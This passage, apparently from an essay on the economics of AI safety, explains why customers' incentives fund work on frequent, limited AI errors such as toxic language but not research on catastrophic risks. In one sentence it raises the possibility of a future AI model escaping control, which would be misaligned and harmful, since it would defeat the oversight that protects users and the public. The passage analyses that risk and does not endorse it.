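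Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, not catastrophes. A travel agency has little reason to pay for research on whether its provider's next AI model might escape control, because the agency's customers would never see that risk in the service they buy.
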